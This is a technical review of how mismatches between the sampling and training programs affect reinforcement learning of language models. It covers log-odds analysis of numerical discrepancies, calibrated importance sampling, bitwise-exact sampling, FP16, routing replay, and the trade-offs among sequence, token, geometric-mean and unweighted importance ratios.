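In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. This happens when the router, which chooses the experts at each layer, gives two of them nearly equal scores. The changed choice alters the input to every later layer. Yu and colleagues recorded which experts the sampler and the trainer chose in a 24-layer model that uses four routed experts per layer. The two programs chose different experts at an average of 3.69 layers per token position and agreed at all 24 layers for only 8 per cent of positions.

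### The log-odds identity

The same disagreement in logits can have very different effects on the ratio. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the sampler's, both at the weights that generated it. Yu and colleagues measure the disagreement by the difference in log-odds:

$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Rearranging this gives $(1-q)/q = e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)/p$. Since $1/q = 1 + (1-q)/q$, multiplying by $p$ gives the ratio $k$ of the two probabilities:

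$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad k - 1 = (1-p)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

Suppose that the sampler's logit for the token is 1.1 lower than the trainer's and the two agree on all other logits. Then $e^{\varepsilon} \approx 3$. If the trainer's probability for the token is $p = 0.1$, the ratio is about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.8$. If $p = 0.99$, it is about $0.99 + 0.01 \times 3 = 1.02$. The factor $1-p$ also appeared in the previous section's approximation for small updates, but here it is exact for a disagreement of any size.

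This algebraic identity is useful because the spread of $\varepsilon$ barely depends on the token's probability. Yu and colleagues checked this on about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model, grouped by $1-p$ from about 0.0000015 to 0.68. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of 1.8 across the groups, while the typical size of the log-ratio varied by a factor of about 320,000. A given value of $\varepsilon$ is therefore about as unusual for a likely token as for an unlikely one, which is not true of a given ratio.

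They took the same measurements on a dense model, with both programs in BF16:

| Log-odds difference $\varepsilon$ | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Size exceeded by one token in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens with size above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest size | 2.1 | 19.4 |

The mixture-of-experts model's standard deviation is three times the dense model's, but its largest value is nine times as large, so its distribution has a heavier tail as well as a wider spread. The comparison covers only one model of each type, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen1.5-14B.

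### How the tail affects the exact ratio

The variance of an exactly weighted gradient depends on the second moment of the ratio, which the identity splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[k^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon} + (1-p)^2 e^{2\varepsilon}\,\big].$$

After reinforcement learning on the mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues scored 510,915 tokens with both programs and calculated the moments of $e^{\varepsilon}$, with and without the factor $1-p$:

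| Quantity | Order one | Order two |
|---|---|---|
| Raw moment, from $e^{\varepsilon}$ | 7.07 | 9.2 million |
| Weighted moment, from $(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$ | 0.16 | 22.9 |

The ratio uses the weighted moments. The first term of the sum above is at most 1, the second is at most 0.32, and the third is 22.9, so the second moment is about 23 or 24. It would be 1 if every weight were left at one. Exact weights remove the bias in each token's probability but raise the bound on the variance more than twentyfold.

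Very few tokens determine these figures. The formula for effective sample size, applied to $e^{\varepsilon}$, gives about three tokens out of the half million, and one token with a ratio of about 3,400 could supply the whole weighted second moment. The text also came from an earlier snapshot of the run than the one the two programs used to score it, so it may contain tokens that the later sampler would almost never produce. Such tokens have exceptionally large ratios. The measurements show that the tail dominates, but another sample could give quite different moments.

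### A cap that depends on the token's probability

The usual remedy is to limit large weights, for example with a fixed cap on the ratio. Yu and colleagues propose *calibrated importance sampling*, which limits $e^{\varepsilon}$ to at most $1 + \lambda$. By the identity, this is the same as using the weight

$$\min\big\{k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big\}.$$

With the default of $\lambda = 2.3$, the calibrated cap is 3.07 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.023 at $p = 0.99$. A disagreement of $e^{\varepsilon} = 10$ produces ratios of 9.1 and 1.09 at these probabilities, and the calibrated cap reduces both. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first ratio to 2 and leave the second unchanged. Below a probability of about 0.565, the calibrated cap is looser than the fixed one, so it introduces less bias on tokens where the model is uncertain.

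The method does not change ratios below one. Such ratios cannot produce extreme weights, and in the trained model they accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the ratio's variance. The implementation sets a floor of 0.005 on $1-p$, because otherwise the cap for nearly certain tokens would be so tight that it would act on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Without this floor, average accuracy on one model fell from 34.8 to 29.0 per cent.

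Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
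| Exact token ratio | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
| Best competing method | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 0.2 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average on all three models, but it led the best competitor by 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The best competitor was IcePop on the first two models and GSPO on the third. IcePop masks tokens whose ratio leaves a fixed interval, and GSPO uses an average ratio for the whole response.

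The tuning also favoured the new method, because Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from a small grid on the first model but left the competing methods at their default settings. The other positive values of $\lambda$ they tried on that model gave between 32.5 and 34.1 per cent, all slightly below IcePop. The results on the other two models are more convincing because $\lambda$ stayed the same. The experiments give good evidence that limiting the weights helps, but weaker evidence that this particular limit is the best.

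The theory does not settle the choice either, since any finite cap has a similar error bound. Yu and colleagues also did not train a dense model, where they expect corrections to matter less. Like the exact token ratio, their weight corrects the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not the probability of reaching that text.

### Training without any mismatch

Comparing corrections does not show how much harm the discrepancy itself does. Zhong and colleagues tested this directly by building VeXact, a sampler whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact and the trainer share one implementation of the model and the same *batch-invariant* kernels, which divide the work and add numbers in a fixed order regardless of what else is in the batch.

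The first experiments used the plain policy gradient with one update per batch, so policy lag and clipping played no part. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model learned competition mathematics with either vLLM or VeXact as the sampler. With vLLM, performance improved until about step 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534 respectively. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

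GRPO gave a similar result on the dense model. VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With vLLM, the outcome depended on which probability formed the denominator of the PPO ratio:

- When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665.
- When the denominator was the sampler's own probability, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

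In the first case, the ratio leaves out the numerical discrepancy. The KL divergence estimated from that ratio stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

The second case is harder to explain, because the denominator is correct. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the updates improve the trainer's probabilities in ways that do not carry over to the sampler. To test this, they recalculated the log-probabilities of past responses after each of the first ten updates on a set of grade-school problems. For 17.3 per cent of tokens, the change in log-probability had the opposite sign to the advantage. They report no such tokens with VeXact, which is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so even an exact gradient step can make some well-rewarded tokens less likely.

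These experiments are good evidence that numerical discrepancy alone can make training collapse. The mixture-of-experts comparison used a single random seed, but the GRPO result held for two more seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model. Collapse is not inevitable, however, since the uncorrected models of Yu and colleagues all finished above their starting accuracy. Responses averaged only about 320 tokens for the one model whose response lengths they report, whereas the large model in the VeXact study could generate up to 20,480, so small differences could accumulate over many more tokens.

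Zhong and colleagues then judged corrections on the dense model against VeXact. One correction rejected a whole response when the sum of $k_t - 1 - \log k_t$ over its tokens exceeded a threshold. Each term is zero when the two programs give a token the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. This worked better than rejecting responses by the ratio of the current policy to the sampler, which also rises as the policy learns. Combining rejection with truncated token weights came closest to the VeXact run. It still discards some useful responses, and there is no obvious way to choose its thresholds without a reference run.

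### Fixes at the source

Other methods reduce the discrepancy itself, leaving less to correct. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes switching both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps eleven significant binary digits instead of eight, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller. In the example with 256 and two ones, FP16 gives 258 in either order. FP16 has a narrower range, though, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales up the loss.

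Qi and colleagues found that FP16 made training more stable, but later tests are less encouraging. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, FP16 without any other correction improved average accuracy by 0.03, 0.24 and 0.27 points on the three mixture-of-experts models, less than the variation between runs. It did not reduce the most extreme disagreements either. On the first model, the largest log-ratio in a typical batch late in training had an absolute value of 12.7 nats with FP16 and 9.5 with BF16. The effect on these models may be small because the sampler and the trainer can still choose different experts when the arithmetic is more precise. Expert choice cannot explain why a dense model with four billion parameters, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained in FP16 in *Beyond Precision*, collapsed much as it had in BF16.

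Batch-invariant kernels, which He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, have the strongest evidence in their favour, because VeXact depends on them. They can remove the discrepancy completely if the trainer and sampler also share the rest of their implementation. However, they are slower because they fix the order of operations, which kernels normally adapt to the batch for speed. Zhong and colleagues point to newer kernels that recover some of the lost speed, and to others that keep the order fixed however many processors share the model.

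*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *routing replay* to address the problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts processed each token, and the trainer then uses the same ones. This requires storing the expert choices for every token and layer.

Measurements by Yu and colleagues give a rough idea of what replay could achieve. They compared the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.343 where the two programs chose different experts in at least one layer, 0.240 where they agreed in every layer, and 0.079 in the dense model. Agreement at the current position therefore closes less than half of the gap to the dense model. Replay might close more of it by also removing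 disagreements at earlier positions, which affect later ones through the model's stored calculations. This effect cannot be isolated in the data, because only 0.25 per cent of tokens followed a prefix on which all the experts matched.

Developers can combine these fixes. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced a final layer that calculates the logits in 32-bit precision. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses such a layer in both sampling and training, along with routing replay. It also runs sampling and training from a single copy of the weights, so only the difference between kernels remains. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that even perfect numerical agreement does not remove the policy lag.

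### Does the discrepancy grow during training?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the discrepancy caused by rounding error changes during training. They trained dense models with four and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, using one update per batch. In the four-billion-parameter run, the discrepancy rose sharply at about step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. A learning rate ten times lower suppressed the rise. They reason that the size of the updates would not affect the discrepancy if it depended only on the number format. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the model amplifies small rounding differences, although they do not test this mechanism directly.

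Their remedy is to reduce the learning rate $\eta$ during training. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $g$ its true gradient, $b$ the bias of the estimated gradient and $V$ its variance. If the slope of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the expected improvement from one update is at least

$$\eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2 + \eta(1 - L\eta)\,g \cdot b - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V + \|b\|^2\big).$$

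For small $\eta$, halving the learning rate roughly halves both the first term, which is the useful progress, and the middle term, but it divides the last term, the penalty for noise, by four. A lower learning rate therefore protects well against variance, but it cannot fix training if the bias points strongly against the true gradient.

Zhang and colleagues halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They base the interval on the step at which responses suddenly become longer. In both models, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, well before the collapse. An interval of about 1.8 times that step worked best. On the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, while 250 only delayed it. The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and a run with masked importance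 weights that had collapsed without it. The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models of the same family, so it may not apply elsewhere.

Li and colleagues instead found a nearly constant discrepancy, but in quite different conditions:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 4 and 8 billion parameters | 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters |
| Sampler | 16-bit | 8-bit |
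| Maximum response length | 8,192 tokens | 377 tokens |
| Length of run | More than 300 steps | 40 steps |
| What they measured | Absolute log-ratio of the whole response | Numerical discrepancy per token |
| Result | Sharp rise at about step 300 | About 0.02 nats throughout |

A log-ratio summed over a response can grow simply because responses get longer, so the difference in definition matters. But length alone does not explain Zhang and colleagues' result, since the sharp rise came about 200 steps after the jump in length. Policy lag is also unlikely to explain it, because they made only one update per batch.

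Li and colleagues kept their runs short to take measurements before any collapse, so their result provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of steps. An 8-bit sampler also starts with a large discrepancy, which could hide a small increase that would be visible with a 16-bit sampler.

The training logs of Yu and colleagues support the view that the discrepancy depends on how the policy changes. In most of their corrected runs, the policy became more confident during training, and the largest log-ratio in a batch grew from around 10 nats to between 16 and 38. It stayed near 10 in the uncorrected run, where confidence changed little. Response length cannot explain the growth, because these values are for single tokens and responses were shorter in the corrected runs. The share of tokens that calibrated importance sampling truncated rose from below 1 per cent to between 4 and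 5 per cent over the first third of training, then levelled off. A cap or rejection threshold that suits the first 40 steps may therefore affect many more tokens later in training.

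## Weighting by whole sequence, by token, by average ratio, or not at all

A response of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 token ratios, and developers have to decide how to turn them into weights for the gradient. The common choices all fit one formula. Let $h_t$ be the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, $r_t$ the ratio of the policy's probability for token $t$ to the sampler's, and $A$ the advantage of the whole response. The expected update is

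$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[ A \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big],$$

and the methods differ in the weight $c_t$. The table shows how widely the logarithm of each weight varies if token log-ratios are independent with standard deviation $s$. The last column uses $s = 0.05$ and 1,000 tokens.

| Weight $c_t$ | What the average update corresponds to | Standard deviation of log-weight | Example |
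|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence ratio | The policy writes the whole response | $s\sqrt{T}$ | 1.6 |
| Token ratio $r_t$ | The policy chooses one token and the sampler writes the rest | $s$ | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean of the token ratios | No standard target | $s/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.0016 |
| 1 (no weight) | The sampler writes the whole response | 0 | 0 |

Only the sequence ratio gives the correct gradient on average, but its variance grows exponentially with length. The other weights introduce some bias but add much less noise.

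### What each weight estimates

For any token $t$, the sequence ratio splits into three factors:

$$\prod_{u=1}^{T} r_u = \Big(\prod_{u<t} r_u\Big) \; r_t \; \Big(\prod_{u>t} r_u\Big).$$

The left factor corrects how often the policy would reach this point in the text, $r_t$ corrects the choice of the next token, and the right factor corrects how the response turns out afterwards. A token weight keeps only $r_t$, so its expected gradient is

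$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ Q_\mu(h_t, v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t) \big],$$

where $Q_\mu(h_t, v)$ is the average advantage when the sampler finishes the response after token $v$.

This can point the update in the wrong direction. Suppose the first token determines whether the answer uses method X or method Y. The sampler succeeds 20 per cent of the time with X and 30 per cent with Y, but the policy has since learned to succeed 80 per cent of the time with X. Token ratios push the first token towards Y because the batch reflects the sampler's success rates. The sequence ratio multiplies the weight of correct answers that use X by four on average, which pushes the first token towards X. A change this large is unlikely within one batch. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy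 Algorithm* that classical theory still guarantees improvement with token ratios if the policy stays close enough to the sampler.

Without any weight, the update does not correct the choice of token either. Yao and colleagues give an example that amounts to one-token responses. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampler chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. The unweighted update changes each answer's logit in proportion to its sampling probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and 0.58, which gives −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. If training continues on the same data, the policy converges to the second answer instead of the best one. Exact weights would replace the sampler's probabilities and average reward with the policy's own. As the second answer became more probable, the average reward would approach 0.8, so the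 update to that answer's logit would shrink towards zero while the update to the best answer's logit stayed positive.

The unweighted update also depends on the baseline. With exact or token weights, subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Without weights, a constant $b$ adds the term

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

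which is zero only while the policy and the sampler agree. A higher baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler, and a lower one pulls it back. Yao and colleagues use this to reinterpret Asymmetric REINFORCE, a method that deliberately lowers the baseline. In their account, lowering the baseline by $\beta$ acts as a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards the model that generated the data.

### The token weight as a first-order approximation

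Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify the token weight by expanding the sequence ratio. They write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and drop all products of two or more $\delta$ terms:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{t<u} \delta_t \delta_u + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The exact objective is the average of the reward $R$ times the sequence ratio, over the sampler's responses. Because $\nabla r_t = r_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$, differentiating the approximation gives

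$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla r_t \Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[ R \sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big],$$

which is the policy gradient with a token weight. The approximation therefore improves as the policy and the sampler become more alike. By this reasoning, Zheng and colleagues recommend reducing both the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag.

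Small differences at each token do not guarantee an accurate approximation, however, because it omits the products of pairs of differences, and a response of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs. If every $\delta_t$ in such a response is 0.001, the sequence ratio is 2.72, while the approximation gives 2. When the differences vary in sign, the approximation is accurate for a typical response only if $s\sqrt{T}$ is well below one. Responses in the main experiments of Zheng and colleagues could reach 32,768 tokens. At that length, $s$ would have to be well below 0.0055, but Mao and colleagues measured a spread of 0.03.

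The average gradient can be accurate even when the expansion fails for individual responses. A token weight omits the product of all the other token ratios, which averages exactly one under the sampler. Omitting this product therefore biases the gradient only to the extent that the product is correlated with $r_t A \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$. If sequence ratios range from 0.01 to 100 but are unrelated to the gradients and to which answers are correct, the token weight is still unbiased. Training creates some correlation because it is meant to make correct answers more likely, but this correlation may be weak over a few updates.

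### GSPO and the average ratio

Earlier in 2025, a team with the same lead author had rejected the token ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a reward for the whole response calls for a weight and a clip that also apply to the whole response. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\Big( \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log r_{i,t} \Big),$$

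where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ and the token ratios compare the policy with the old policy. For each prompt, GSPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big( s_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i \big).$$

Before clipping, a response contributes the following gradients under the two methods:

$$\text{GSPO: } \; s_i A_i \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}), \qquad \text{GRPO: } \; A_i \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t r_{i,t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}).$$

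GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, while GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. Both divide by response length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token answer.

Taking the $T$-th root of the sequence ratio divides its logarithm by $T$, which reduces the logarithm's standard deviation from $s\sqrt{T}$ to $s/\sqrt{T}$. With $s = 0.05$ and 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.0005. As responses get longer, the sequence ratio becomes noisier, while the geometric mean becomes steadier because it averages more terms.

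This weight is stable, but it loses most of its corrective power. For responses of a fixed length $T$, multiplying the sampler's probability by the geometric mean gives $\pi_\theta^{1/T}\mu^{1-1/T}$, up to a normalising constant. At 1,000 tokens, the exponent is 0.999 for the sampler and 0.001 for the policy. The exponents also vary with response length. In practice, the weight is so close to one that GSPO behaves almost exactly like an unweighted gradient with a clip on whole responses.

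The clip range has to be correspondingly narrow. Zheng and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.0003 and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. They divide by length partly so that one range can work for all lengths, but a fixed range still clips short responses more often. If the log-ratios averaged zero and had the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of the log-weight would be about 0.001 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0003 at 10,000. If half the responses had positive advantages, the clip would then remove about 36 per cent of the 1,000-token responses and 13 per cent of the 10,000-token ones.

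Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The comparison cannot establish this, because GSPO changes the weight, the unit of clipping and the effective strictness of the limit at once. Clipping a whole response also removes all of its tokens, most of which may have had ordinary ratios.

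GSPO's clearest practical benefit is for mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the experts that processed a given response had changed, so token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO did not converge properly unless the trainer reused the experts that the old policy had chosen, a technique called routing replay. GSPO trained stably without it. For the same compute, GSPO also reached higher training rewards and better scores on competition mathematics and programming than GRPO with replay. These are the developers' own results on one model, although they tuned GRPO's clip range for the comparison and later used GSPO to train the released Qwen3 models.

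A single outlying token barely changes GSPO's weights but can make it clip a whole response. Suppose one token in a response of 1,000 has a log-ratio of +4 and the rest have zero. If the answer is wrong, GRPO multiplies that token's gradient by 55, because its clip does not limit high ratios when the advantage is negative, while GSPO gives every token a weight of 1.004. If the answer is correct, GRPO drops only the outlying token from the gradient. GSPO drops the entire response, because the response's ratio exceeds 1 by 0.004, ten times what the clip allows.

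### One sample for each token

Zheng and colleagues also make the more basic objection that token ratios add noise without correcting the distribution. Importance sampling corrects an average over many samples, but a batch usually contains only one token drawn from the next-token distribution at any given prefix.

The answer is to treat each token as an action. At any prefix, the weighted gradient has the correct average over the sampler's possible choices:

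$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mu(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[ \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{\mu(v \mid h)} f(v) \Big] = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)}[f(v)].$$

This holds for a single draw, but averaging over the million or so prefixes in a batch of 1,000 responses reduces the noise, even though no prefix appears twice. PPO relies on the same principle in robotics, where a robot almost never returns to the same position and speed. The objection would also apply to an exact sequence ratio, because a batch contains only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

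The amount of noise matters, however. When token log-ratios are normal with $s = 0.05$, token weights raise the average squared weight only from 1 to about 1.0025. In the mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured, a few extreme disagreements between trainer and sampler raised it to about 23. The case against token ratios is therefore strong only when the ratios have heavy tails.

### Blocks and segments

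A compromise is to split the response into blocks of $b$ tokens and weight every token in a block by the product of the block's ratios. The log-weight then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{b}$, regardless of the response's length. With $s = 0.05$ and blocks of 100 tokens, the variance of the weight is about 0.28. This weight accounts for changes in nearby tokens but does not correct for the text before and after the block. Longer blocks reduce this bias, but the variance grows exponentially with block length.

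When a model uses tools or holds a conversation, one turn is a natural segment. The geometric mean of a segment's ratios would be steadier than their product, but it would not correspond to a standard target, and neither does GSPO's weight. For tasks with several turns, Zheng and colleagues offer GSPO-token, a variant that keeps one weight and one clip for the whole response but lets each token have its own advantage. If all the advantages are equal, its gradient is identical to GSPO's.

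### An argument for no weight

Yao and colleagues show that an unweighted update can make sense whatever model produced the data. They start with the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_{\text{cur}}$. The policy that maximises this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{cur}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$. Taking logarithms shows that, at this optimum, the quantity

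$$a_i = R_i - \tau \big( \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{cur}}(y_i \mid x) \big)$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. A natural loss is therefore the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs of the $K$ available responses. At the start of the update, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{cur}}$ and all the log-ratios are zero, so one gradient step moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

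where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group. This is the ordinary group update without an importance weight, and the derivation never assumes that the responses came from the current policy.

The argument does not guarantee that training will find the best policy, because the loss leads to the optimum only if the available responses cover enough of the possibilities, and each update takes only one step towards the loss's minimum. In the example with three answers, this update converges to the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far each update can go or choosing the training data more carefully, for example by giving more weight to responses with high rewards.

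### Tests that remove the weight

Several groups have trained models with and without the importance weight. Their data varied in staleness, and the mismatch between the sampling and training policies did not always come from old model parameters.

| Training task | Source of mismatch | Age of the data, in updates | Effect of removing the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, GRPO | Policy lag | 0 or 1 | Slightly lower reward |
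| Grade-school mathematics, token weights | Policy lag | Up to 23 | Almost none |
| Mathematics, GSPO weights | Policy lag | Up to 7 | Almost none |
| Answers revised after a critique | Different prompt | 0 | More stable and more accurate |
| Competition mathematics, 8-bit sampler | Numerical discrepancy | 0 | Rapid collapse |

Zhang and colleagues separately tested the ratio's two roles in GRPO, weighting and clipping, on the Countdown puzzle. One version kept the clip but set the weight to one, and another kept the weight but removed the clip. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 steps with two updates per batch. Removing the weight barely affected stability and slightly lowered the reward, while removing the clip made training unstable. The weight was also unnecessary for stability in GSPO and in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

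The weight could have little effect in this test because each update used a different half of the batch. The ratio was exactly one for the first half, and the policy had changed by only one update before the second. Zhang and colleagues accept that removing the weight biases the gradient, and they limit their claim to training with few updates per batch.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, was an exception to the finding about clipping. Its final reward was 0.74 with both the weight and the clip, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 with the division and 0.9 without it. The run lasted only 300 steps, so Dr. GRPO may still need clipping in longer training. An objective with neither weight nor clip collapsed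 after 120 to 180 steps in both of their runs, but adding a strong KL penalty prevented the collapse.

Yao and colleagues tested much older data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics in several settings, including one with data 8 to 23 updates old. With a clip range of 0.2 on either side, the weighted and unweighted versions performed almost identically, while training without weighting or clipping collapsed. A much wider range, from 0.4 to 3, made the unweighted version learn faster without losing stability, except when all the data came from the initial model.

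This is better evidence than the Countdown result, but the narrow clip favours the unweighted version. In both versions, the clip removes many of the tokens for which the weight would matter most.

Yao and colleagues tested GSPO with and without its weight on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using data up to seven updates old. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Yao and colleagues call this result preliminary, but it is unsurprising. The weight is a geometric mean over hundreds or thousands of tokens and usually differs from one by a fraction of a per cent, so removing it changes almost nothing. The result supports their view that GSPO works because of its clip, but it provides little evidence about weights that differ substantially from one.

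Song and colleagues report the clearest benefit from removing the weight. They train a model to produce, without seeing a critique, the answers it wrote after reading one. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles and competition mathematics, two versions with clipped weights were unstable, and the version without weights was more accurate. These experiments used token ratios, so the exponential variance of the full-sequence ratio cannot explain the instability.

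The mismatch in this study came entirely from the critique in the prompt, not from stale data. The bias also helped the method, because the model would rarely write the corrected answer without the critique, so an exact weight would suppress the answers it is supposed to learn. Song and colleagues reinforce the imitation by using the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If 30 per cent of first attempts and 80 per cent of revised answers are correct, the revised answers have an average advantage of +0.5. Stale data usually come from a weaker policy, so imitating them offers no comparable benefit.

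### Limiting updates without a ratio

If the ratio matters mainly for clipping, a different limit could replace it. Zhang and colleagues propose *likelihood-gated policy optimisation* (LGPO), which needs only the current policy's probabilities. It averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and removes the response's gradient if the average is above −0.15, or a typical token probability of about 0.86.

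They base this rule on a result about KL divergence. If an update changes the probability of one outcome from $p$ to $p + \delta$, the smallest possible KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Changing a probability by 0.005 produces a divergence of about 0.00005 nats at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0013 nats at $p = 0.99$, or 25 times as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from very likely responses moves the policy disproportionately far.

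The formula assumes the same change in probability in both cases, but a gradient step changes the two probabilities by different amounts. If an update changes the token's logit by a fixed amount $\Delta$, its probability changes by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. The KL divergence is then about $p(1-p)\Delta^2/2$, which is 25 times *smaller* at 0.99 than at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam, their optimiser, rescales updates so that they depend little on the size of the gradient. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, in which confident tokens still contribute less than uncertain ones.

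The experiments support the gate better than the theory does. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the gate does more than shrink the batch. Gating only the likely responses with positive advantages also failed. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 1.6 per cent for GSPO's clip. About half of the gated tokens had zero advantage, so they would not have contributed to the gradient, and most of the others came from wrong answers.

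After training on mathematics with four updates per batch, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0 per cent on four benchmarks with LGPO and 25.5 with GRPO. With a smaller mathematics model, the averages were 34.0 and 33.0. These differences are too small to show an advantage in accuracy, but LGPO shortened an epoch from 3.37 to 2.85 hours because it did not have to recompute old probabilities. It also remained stable on Countdown with up to 16 updates per batch, where its final reward was 0.76 and GRPO's was 0.66. Both looser and tighter thresholds eventually destabilised training.

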